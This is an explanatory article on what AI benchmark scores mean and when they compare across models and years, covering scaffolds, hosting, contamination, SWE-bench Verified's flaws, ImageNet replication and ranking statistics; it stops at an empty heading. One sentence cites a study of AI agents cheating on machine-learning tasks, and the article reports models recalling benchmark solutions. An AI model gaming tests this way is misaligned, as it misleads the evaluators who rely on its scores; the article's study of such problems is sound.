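# What AI benchmark scores mean and when they can be compared across models and years

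## What a benchmark score is and what an anchor would be

An AI benchmark is a standardised test made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule that turns an AI system's answers into a score. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new model (a trained AI system, such as the ones behind chatbots). Researchers use the scores to track progress, and the European Union's AI Act treats them as one factor in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) explains that the word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a solid surface from which surveyors measured heights.

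A surveyor's benchmark is useful because it stays in place. Most AI benchmarks have no such fixed point. Nothing outside the test determines what a score of 60 or 85 means, so whether a reader can compare two scores depends on what else was the same when evaluators produced them. This matters because benchmarks have influenced the direction of AI research as well as measured its progress. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep-learning boom to 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals at classifying the pictures in a benchmark called ImageNet.

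Capability benchmarks test what a model can do, such as solving a physics problem or repairing a program. Safety benchmarks test what a model does when it could act otherwise, such as whether it helps with a crime on request or invents a source. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public record on AI progress, treats capability and propensity (what a model tends to do) as separate things to measure. A failure on a capability test may only mean that the tester wrote a poor prompt or allowed too little time. A safety score is the rate of a behaviour over a particular set of situations, so it changes with the situations even if the model stays the same. Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, are capability benchmarks, although people run them for safety reasons.

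### From a construct to "85%"

A score of 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, means 168 or 169 right answers. Readers usually care less about those particular questions than about whether the model is good at scientific reasoning. Scientific reasoning is the construct, the general property that the test is meant to measure and that nobody can observe directly. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes the step from 430 right answers out of 500 to "strong reasoning ability" as a leap. Justifying it takes evidence of validity that the score does not contain. *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that many rest on unclear definitions of the construct.

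Next, somebody picks the items, which are the individual questions or tasks. On GPQA Diamond, each item is worth half a percentage point, and a model that guesses at random will score about 25%.

The prompt, the text that presents the question to the model, comes next. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research group that runs such tests independently, compares four common programs for running GPQA Diamond. They use three wordings of the instruction and three default settings for "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. When Epoch AI ran one model, gpt-oss, with various prompts and temperatures, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. On 198 questions, that spread is not statistically significant, and repeated runs at a single setting varied about as much.

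GPQA Diamond needs almost no scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Tests of longer work need one, and the choice of scaffold greatly affects scores. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Evaluators often rent models with public weights from one of many hosting companies, and some hosts cut answers short or return errors. The Decoder reports that in Epoch AI's tests, the model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and less than 40% through others. In these tests, Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers, which it does not do for published scores, so the low figures are closer to a worst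 case than to what usually reaches a leaderboard.

The last step is grading. For multiple choice, a short program searches the model's answer for a letter. For code, evaluators run the model's program against a set of tests. For open answers, a second language model often grades the response, and a different grader can give a different score. The results go into a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, which Stanford AIMS Lab calls the response matrix. A model's percentage score is the average of its row. For GPQA Diamond, evaluators usually also average over 8 to 32 runs.

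Costa puts all of these choices into one equation. With words in place of most of its symbols, it reads:

$$\text{score} = h_{\text{test}}\big(\theta_{\text{model}} \;\big|\; \text{prompt},\ \text{budget},\ \text{judge}\big) + \text{noise}$$

The symbol *θ* stands for how much of the construct the model has on the date of the test, and *h* for how this version of the benchmark turns that into a score. "Prompt" includes the scaffold, "budget" is the computing that the model may spend on its answers, and "judge" is whatever grades them. The equation lets a reader compare two scores term by term, though Costa does not estimate it. "85% on GPQA Diamond" specifies the benchmark but omits most of the other terms. Some evaluators do report them. Epoch AI, for instance, states that it runs each model at the provider's default temperature and with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions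 that precede a question).

Missing details may matter little on a simple test. When Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores developers reported with those from its own independent runs, most agreed closely.

### What fixed points did for the thermometer

Early thermometers had a similar problem. They could show that one thing was warmer than another, but each device had its own scale. Renaissance makers often set the top and bottom marks by the hottest and coldest days of that year, according to *Kelvin*, a history by the US standards institute NIST. A benchmark's 0% and 100% marks likewise depend on the questions chosen for it, so 85% on one test may have no relation to 85% on another.

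A fixed point is an event that always takes place at the same temperature and that anyone can reproduce. With two of them a maker can stand the instrument in melting ice and mark the level of the liquid, hold it in steam and mark the level again, and divide the space between into 100 parts. A level *L* then becomes

$$100 \times \frac{L - L_{\text{ice}}}{L_{\text{steam}} - L_{\text{ice}}}$$

degrees. The width of the tube and the size of the bulb drop out, so two instruments from different cities, or from different centuries, give readings that people can set side by side. An anchor for AI scores would do the same job. It is something that evaluators hold fixed and that gives the scale its meaning.

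Finding good fixed points took a long time. *Evolution of temperature measurement* (Machin, 2024) lists melting butter and a deep cellar under the Paris Observatory among the early attempts, and shows a thermometer of 1754 with 18 scales, so that the owner could convert between them. Boiling water became an anchor only together with instructions for boiling it, because its boiling point varies with air pressure and even with the vessel. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of that name, gives the chemist Gay-Lussac's 1812 figures of 101.232 °C in glass and 100.000 °C in metal. A committee that the Royal Society formed in 1776 had already recommended a standard pressure and advised users to submerge the whole thermometer in the boiling water or its steam.

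The first makers of thermometers did not know what temperature was, so we may be able to build a scale for "reasoning ability" without first knowing whether it is a real quantity, as temperature is. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that the metre and the degree both began as conventions, and they see no objection in principle to building scales for cognitive abilities in the same way. That seems right, but it leaves open whether AI has a reference point as stable as the melting point of ice.

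### Candidate anchors for AI

The simplest candidate for an anchor is a fixed set of items that every model answers, year after year. These items become easier for models if they leak into training data, and they stop being informative once models answer nearly all of them correctly.

Contamination is the leak of test questions or their answers into a model's training data. Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* considers it almost inevitable because modern training sets are so large. A contaminated test can still look reliable. Stanford AIMS Lab imagines a coding benchmark copied from a tutorial website, where the rankings barely change between runs but the top models are the ones that trained on that site.

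A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the top that it no longer separates the best of them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, the older ones more often. GPQA took unusually long to saturate, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) counts it as clearly saturated too. A GPQA score of 85%, once newsworthy, is now unremarkable.

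Evaluators can instead hold a reference model fixed and grade every new model against it. However, the provider may alter or withdraw the reference model, and it stops being useful once new models all beat it easily. *The Metanym Game* (2026), a benchmark without an answer key, sets its reference model at 7 on the scale. When another model clearly passes 7, it becomes the new reference and the organisers rescore the models. Without rescoring, a 7 would represent a different level of performance after the change. Romero and colleagues are wary of any scale that takes its reference point from a population of models, because the population changes so fast.

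Human performance is a useful anchor because people have some idea what it means, but it varies with who is tested and with the time and tools they get. Romero and colleagues report that specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, while the leading models in their comparison score 85–88%. Those models were "above human level" relative to one group of specialists under one set of conditions. Costa warns against treating a single historical score as a fixed measure of human ability.

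The last candidate for an anchor is an outside result, such as work that a client accepts or an actual security breach. It drifts because clients, users and defenders change their behaviour as models improve, so the same score can go with a different outcome two years later. A more basic difficulty, according to Stanford AIMS Lab, is that a perfect outside measure of reasoning would leave little need for the benchmark.

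### Four comparisons that look alike

People compare two scores in at least four situations, which differ a good deal in what changes besides the model.

| Comparison | Usually the same | Often different, besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, one evaluator, one day | Items, prompt, scaffold, grading rule | Hosting company; how well the shared prompt suits each model |
| Two developers' own reports | The benchmark's name | Prompt, scaffold, computing budget, sometimes the items |
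| Successive releases from one developer | Much of the testing routine | Benchmark version, scaffold, computing budget, exposure to the items |
| Models years apart | Often very little | Everything above, and frequently the benchmark itself |

Even the test items can differ between scores reported under the same benchmark name. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble.

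An evaluator comparing two models on the same day needs a common protocol but no anchor, since they can run both models again under whatever conditions a critic proposes. A comparison across several years does need an anchor, because the older model may no longer be available and the test it took may be saturated. Many pairs of models also have no benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also from Epoch AI, tries to solve this problem with a latent scale, which a statistical model infers from many overlapping tests.

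### "Better", "twice the jump", "twice as good"

Even if the anchor holds, it matters what kind of scale the numbers form. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by how their numbers can be altered without changing what they represent.

An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but any other numbers in the same order would work as well. "Model A is better than model B" needs only an ordinal scale, and order is often the most reliable information a benchmark gives. Koyejo notes in *Compass and certificate* that when researchers built a new test set for ImageNet in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Koyejo calls such a test "a bad thermometer and a good compass", but warns that contamination or training aimed at the test can change the order too.

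On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts. Warming from 20 to 40 °C is twice the warming from 10 to 20 °C, and this holds in Fahrenheit too. A claim that this year's release made "twice the jump" of last year's requires an interval scale. Strictly speaking, so does an average, although Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely average ordinal scores and often learn something from it.

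Equal gaps between percentage scores don't necessarily mean equal differences in ability, because the gaps depend on the mix of questions. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions. Model A solves 80% of the easy questions and none of the hard ones, B solves all the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and C solves all the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. They score 40, 60 and 80, with 20 points between each model and the next. If the test instead had 80 easy and 20 hard questions, and the models solved the same share of each kind, they would score 64, 84 and 92. The gap between B and C would shrink from 20 points to 8. The order would stay the same only because no model does worse than the one before it on either kind of question.

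Fixed points alone do not make the steps on a scale equal. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) argues that thermometers became recognisable as measuring quantity, and not just order, through the work of the chemist Joseph Black around 1760. Fahrenheit's scale was several decades old by then.

A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length and the kelvin scale do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard example: an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. In kelvins, the temperatures are about 333 and 303, so the first is only about 10% higher. Calling one model "twice as good" as another also requires a ratio scale. A model that scores 84% on GPQA Diamond answers twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 42%. But blind guessing earns 25%, and measured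 from there, the stronger model's score is about three and a half times the weaker model's. Neither 0% nor 25% marks the absence of scientific ability, and nobody has shown what score would.

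## When the same test gives comparable scores

Two models' scores on the same benchmark are directly comparable if both models had the same items and grading rule, the same test procedure, and the same chance to prepare. If any of these differed, part of the gap between the scores comes from the test rather than the models. Preparation is the easiest to overlook because it happens during training, often months before anyone runs the test.

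### Effort, token limits and hosting

In Epoch AI's experiments, the scaffold and the hosting company affected scores more than the prompt and temperature did. Scaffolds make the most difference to weaker models. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one.

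Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the amount they write affects how well they do. Evaluators control this amount with a setting for reasoning effort, often low, medium or high, and a cap on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may produce. If the cap is too low, the answer breaks off and usually counts as wrong. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, and that several hosts allow fewer. Other hosts cut answers off below the limit they advertise. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct effort setting from the service that relayed the requests, so the model performed the same at all three levels, and any result published as "high effort" would have been mislabelled.

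The interface a program uses to send requests to a model can also affect the model's score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports a difference of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its Responses interface, and the developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, where the model serves a simulated customer. Hosts also make more mistakes with new models than with established ones. An open model may therefore score lower in its first week than it would two months later, and look weaker than it is compared with older models.

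### One procedure for all, or each model at its best

Evaluators can either use the same scaffold for every model or give each model the one that suits it. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models. Evaluators who tune the scaffold to each model may be tempted to keep adjusting it until the score on that test goes up. But as *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* acknowledges, developers train their models to work with particular tools, so a standard scaffold can favour models trained with similar ones.

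The two methods suit different purposes. A company that wants to plug a model into its own software should look at results from a common scaffold. Someone who is buying a finished coding product, or who worries about what a skilled attacker could do with a model, needs to know how well it performs with the best scaffold available. In 2024, when OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track the risks of autonomous models, it pointed out that outsiders keep improving scaffolds, so a test with a poor one understates what the model can do. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an independent auditor run both versions and publish both scores. That seems right, provided the auditor also states the effort setting and the token budget, because a model's "best" score has no clear meaning without a limit on the resources used.

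Developers currently run most of the widely quoted tests themselves, and they keep changing their methods. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's 2026 post about SWE-bench Verified, traces the changes on that benchmark. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran 489 of the 500 problems and gave the model three tools, including a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500, dropped the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6 and set it to maximum effort for Mythos and Opus 4.7. The number of trials it averaged went from 5 to 25 and back to 5. OpenAI changed its method less, but from o3-mini onwards it used only 477 problems.

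Some of these changes matter more than others. Averaging 25 trials instead of 5 makes a score more stable without systematically raising or lowering it. But turning on reasoning changes what the score measures, and so does majority voting, where evaluators sample many answers and count only the most common one. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, OpenAI sampled 64 answers per question for o1 and 8 for o3. By GPT-5, it appears to have dropped the voting and added tools.

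Missing problems can change a score only within a range that is easy to calculate. A model that scores 75% on 477 problems has solved about 358. On the full 500, it would score between 71.6%, if it failed all 23 missing problems, and 76.2%, if it solved them all. That range is wide enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

Procedures sometimes have to change because tools improve and old settings stop making sense. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites Euro NCAP, the European car crash-testing programme, which has revised its tests repeatedly since 1997 and marks ratings from different eras as not comparable.

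### Which scores developers publish

Developers also decide which scores the public sees most. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of those benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared with only one model.

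Even the most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common, a translated version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, appeared in 24.5%. If developers chose their benchmarks independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time, and both include the translated MMLU about 6% of the time. These figures are rough because developers do not choose independently, but they show how quickly the chance of overlap falls for less popular benchmarks.

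Choosing which scores to report can mislead readers even when every score is accurate. Suppose two equally good models each take 20 tests, and each developer announces only its own model's five best results. Both models will look like the leader. Epoch AI compared self-reported GPQA scores with independent ones and found that most agreed closely, which suggests that missing scores are a bigger concern than false ones. Some developers also highlight tests they wrote themselves. Baack and colleagues count 36 benchmarks that a developer wholly or partly created and then used on its own model.

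Announcements also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others classed it as a test of reasoning, agents or "cost-efficient intelligence". Criticism of a benchmark seems to have little effect on its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the test's mentions in 2025 announcements came after that report.

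None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety, but developers may still have run safety tests. Baack and colleagues looked at announcements and left out model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers usually report safety results. They also covered only one year, so they cannot tell whether selection is getting worse.

### SWE-bench Verified from launch to withdrawal

The meaning of a score can change as the test items age, even if evaluators keep the procedure the same and publish everything. SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case. Each item starts from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and must change the code to resolve the problem. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken.

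The original SWE-bench came out in 2023, and many of its items turned out to be unfair. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the items, with three reviewing each, and removed any item in which at least one of them found a serious fault. This ruled out 68.3% of the items screened, mostly because the hidden tests could reject a correct solution or because the issue report did not say clearly what to do. OpenAI kept 500 of the rest.

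GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and, with its best scaffold, 33.2% on the new version. The model had not improved, so it would be wrong to read the two scores as a trend. Part of the rise could have come from a larger share of easy items, but OpenAI found that success rates also rose among items of similar difficulty, as they should if the screening had removed impossible ones.

For about a year and a half, developers treated SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asks whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently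 in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function with a name that the problem description never mentions. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. The other 7 had assorted faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found hard, but the 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500. If a model without inside knowledge could solve none of them, it could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. This ceiling is approximate, because OpenAI describes the faulty problems as "extremely difficult or impossible" and a model might guess some of the hidden requirements. Most failures were real when models solved a third of the problems, but many of the failures at 80% probably came from faults in the test.

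A model trained on the original repair can pass a faulty test by reproducing a detail that the bug report leaves out. OpenAI identified 31 problems that GPT-5.2 had solved although they should have been almost impossible. They account for about six points, as much as the whole field had gained in six months. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the model's written reasoning identified as an addition to the web framework Django around version 4.1. A programmer who follows Django might know that too, so it is unclear whether this example shows contamination or ordinary knowledge, but in either case the model got credit for recalling the project's history.

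OpenAI then tested for memorisation directly. For each problem, GPT-5 had 15 turns to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for details. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. Gemini 3 Flash produced one repair, with the correct line numbers, when given little more than the problem's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. This proves that the models' training data included some of the material. The test did not measure how many points they gained from it, and OpenAI gives no estimate for each model. Two contaminated models may have gained different amounts, so even their ranking is uncertain.

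OpenAI had warned of contamination when it launched the benchmark, since the problems came from public code. Developers can search their training data for copies, but these searches miss some contamination. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which studies how AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, summarises why: a filter that looks for matching text can miss a paraphrased question, and a dataset derived from a benchmark can carry its content without repeating its wording. Information can also leak without copying if developers repeatedly test new versions on the same questions and keep whichever scores best.

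OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same probing found less contamination and no complete fixes reproduced word for word. The next day, in a post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a critic agreed that many of the old tasks were broken but disagreed with the choice of replacement. Epoch AI still lists the old benchmark but labels it "Flawed". According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it runs 484 of the 500 problems and significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so even Epoch AI's own scores from before and after the upgrade need to be compared with care. For FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the old and new versions separately, which makes their scores harder to confuse.

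### New items and the ImageNet re-creation

The obvious remedy for overused test items is to write new ones by the same method. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried this with ImageNet, the image benchmark behind the deep-learning boom, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* By then researchers had been tuning their models on the same pictures for almost ten years, and many suspected that the scores were specific to those pictures.

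The team went back to Flickr, the photo site that had supplied the original pictures, and collected others uploaded at around the same time. They recruited annotators through the same online marketplace and gave them the original instructions. They built a new test from 10,000 of the pictures that passed and ran old and new models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that had won in 2012, went from 56.5% to 44.0%.

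The order hardly changed. The leader dropped to third place and the fourth model rose to first, but their new scores were practically equal, and AlexNet came 64th both times. A straight line described the relation between old and new accuracy well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

with both in percent. The slope is evidence against the suspicion of overfitting. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old pictures, the latest models should have lost the most on new ones. With a slope above 1, they lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were simply a little harder, despite all their care.

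Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found out why, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. The original team had tried to match the two sets by "selection frequency", the share of annotators who agree that a picture shows what its label says. But they had only about ten annotators per picture, so each estimate was noisy. The paper compares this to flipping coins ten times each to separate trick coins that always land heads from fair ones. A few fair coins will land heads every time and be mistaken for trick coins. Flickr pictures were less clear on average than ImageNet pictures, so a high estimate for a Flickr picture was more likely to be luck than the same estimate for an ImageNet picture.

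Engstrom and colleagues had 40 annotators look at each picture and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this difference, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points that models had lost on average remained unexplained. Most of the original drop, which Recht and colleagues had equated with roughly five years of progress, came from a subtle error in choosing pictures. New items can therefore show whether an old ranking still holds, but their scores can't be compared directly with the old ones unless somebody measures the difference in difficulty.

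Language models may not keep the same stable order, because the ImageNet models generally learned from the same training pictures, while each developer of language models assembles its own training data and often keeps it secret.

### Training on the test task

A developer can legitimately prepare a model for a benchmark without showing it any test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for AI agents and compares each with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check can catch leaked questions, but it does not remove the benefit of practising the kind of work that the benchmark contains.

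In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term "training on the test task" for practices that include adding questions and answers to the training data and choosing training data by how much it raises benchmark scores. They consider these practices legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but show that they can distort comparisons between models.

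They tested 56 base models, which are models before the extra training that turns them into chatbots. One test was MMLU, which covers general knowledge in multiple-choice form, and the other was GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers were beginning to describe this kind of preparation in their technical reports. Then they fitted an equation to the scores:

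$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c) + \delta N + r + \text{noise}$$

*A* is accuracy and *C* is the amount of computing used in the main stage of training. A model trained with computing up to *c* does no better than guessing, which gives an accuracy of *r*. Accuracy then rises with the logarithm of computing, at a rate α. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so δ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computing.

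That advantage, which looks like progress in both knowledge and mathematics, was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. It shrank to about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero, after the researchers gave all the models, old and new, a short extra round of training (fine-tuning) on the same practice material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Most of the change came from the older models, some of which rose from the level of guessing to far better scores.

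Leaked test questions could also have given newer models an advantage, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried two question formats on MMLU and two other tests, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). In the usual multiple-choice format, the model sees four options and picks a letter. In the "cloze" format, it sees only the question, and evaluators check which of the four answers it rates as the most likely continuation.

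| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, multiple choice | Gap, cloze format | Gap, multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 12.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 11.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Both formats used the same questions, so if newer models had memorised the answers, they should have kept some of their lead in the cloze format. Instead the lead nearly vanished, which suggests that they had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

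Fine-tuning might also close the gap by erasing real differences between models, so the researchers ran an experiment in the other direction. They took only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each on the practice material. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After both the originals and the copies received the practice, the lead disappeared again. Practice of this kind is therefore enough to produce a gap of the observed size. This does not prove that it produced the gap in every newer model, because most developers do not publish their training data.

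The result is also consistent with real progress, because it applies to models trained with equal amounts of computing, and newer models are often trained with far more. Some newer models also cost much less to run. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which is almost nine times its size and took a similar amount of computing to train. People who use a model without further training also benefit from its skill at a task's format. But a higher MMLU score does not by itself show that a model knows more.

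### The same training before the test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose that evaluators give every model the same practice before a test, since nobody can reliably detect or prevent practice. They compare such practice to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban such training, and it became common.

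Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, which made 1,464 fine-tuned models, and asked whether different benchmarks would now rank the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which goes through every pair of models and asks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

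$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Without the extra training, the average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means that, ignoring ties, they ordered about 76% of pairs of models the same way. With the training, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics tests, the correlation rose from 0.55, only slightly above average, to 0.84.

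Fine-tuning might have increased agreement between the rankings by making the models artificially alike. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. For base models, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78, which suggests that fine-tuning brought out differences that already existed. For models that had already had chatbot training, the average was only 0.51. The choice of benchmarks may also make the method look slightly better than it is, because the team left out six on which fine-tuning had gone wrong, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

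The method measures how well a model can perform after extra training, which is most useful to someone who plans to adapt a model to their own task. Someone who wants to use a chatbot as it is still needs its score without that training.

Fine-tuning also costs money, and many newer benchmarks come without practice material. The models in the experiment had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their commercial models, so the method is hardest to apply to many of the models people most want to compare.

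## What rankings and leaderboards show

"Model B ranks above model A" is the weakest claim that two scores can support. It requires only that B would come out ahead again under the same conditions, and the scale doesn't need fixed points or equal steps. The claim can still be wrong, because B's lead may be luck or may depend on the method used to combine results from several tests. A ranking built from head-to-head contests also depends on which models took part.

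### Leads and luck

Suppose A and B answer the same 500 questions, and A gets 400 right (80%) and B 415 (83%). Would B also lead on another 500 questions of the same kind? The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one such set to the next. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which gives about 1.8 points for A and 1.7 for B. If the two results were independent, as they would be if each model had answered its own 500 questions, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of the two squares, or about 2.5 points. B's lead of 3 points is then only 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would end up at least that far apart more than a fifth of the time.

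But A and B answered the same questions. If the set happens to contain many easy ones, both scores rise and the gap between them barely changes. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, are no help in deciding which is better, so only the disagreements matter. Suppose there are 55 of them, and B alone is right on 35 and A alone on 20. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the lead in standard errors would be

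$$\frac{35 - 20}{\sqrt{35 + 20}} \approx 2.0$$

The lead looks stronger because the first calculation assumed much more disagreement. Two unrelated models with these scores would disagree on about 151 questions. Models that tend to miss the same questions disagree on fewer, so chance has less effect on the gap between their scores. But 2.0 is barely past the usual threshold of 1.96, and by an exact coin-toss calculation, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time. This is fair but not strong evidence that B is better.

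Readers cannot make the paired comparison from the totals of 80% and 83% alone. The two models could have as few as 15 disagreements, which would put the lead at 3.9 standard errors, or as many as 185, which would put it at 1.1. Checking whether the error bars overlap doesn't settle it either, since the 95% intervals in this example, roughly 80 ± 3.5 and 83 ± 3.3, overlap a good deal despite the paired result. For readers to make the comparison, the evaluator has to publish the results question by question, or at least the number of disagreements.

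### These questions or questions like them

The calculation so far treats the 500 questions as a sample from a larger pool. Someone who cares only about those 500 questions needs a different calculation. If each model gave the same answers on every run, B's lead on those questions would be certain.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report, NIST AI 800-3, that distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

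The reason is easiest to see by splitting the uncertainty into two parts. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nK}$$

The first term arises because the model finds some questions easier than others, and the second because it can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The first term disappears for benchmark accuracy because the questions are fixed. If a model averages 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and three quarters of the variance lies between questions, going from one run to eight cuts the standard error of its benchmark accuracy from 1.4 points to 0.5. The standard error of its generalized accuracy falls only from 2.8 to 2.5. Repeated runs therefore measure the score on this test more precisely but do little to show how the model would do on other questions.

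NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, a technique common in other fields, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The technique estimates each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty together. It often gives narrower intervals than a simple average but requires more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data. It can also separate variation in a system's results on the same question from variation between questions. The systems averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. One task asks about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the systems were more consistent on each table question, but their results varied more from one table question to the next.

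The report asks evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions, but it does not prescribe a formula. This seems reasonable, because B's 3-point lead can be weak, borderline or certain depending on which statistical model they choose.

A common assumption is that questions are independent once a model's ability is taken into account. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested this on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by the company Hugging Face. They tried six statistical structures for the results, and all six left correlations between some pairs of questions unexplained. Five hundred questions that partly repeat one another provide less information than 500 independent ones, so the usual standard error may be too small.

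### Equal totals with different strengths

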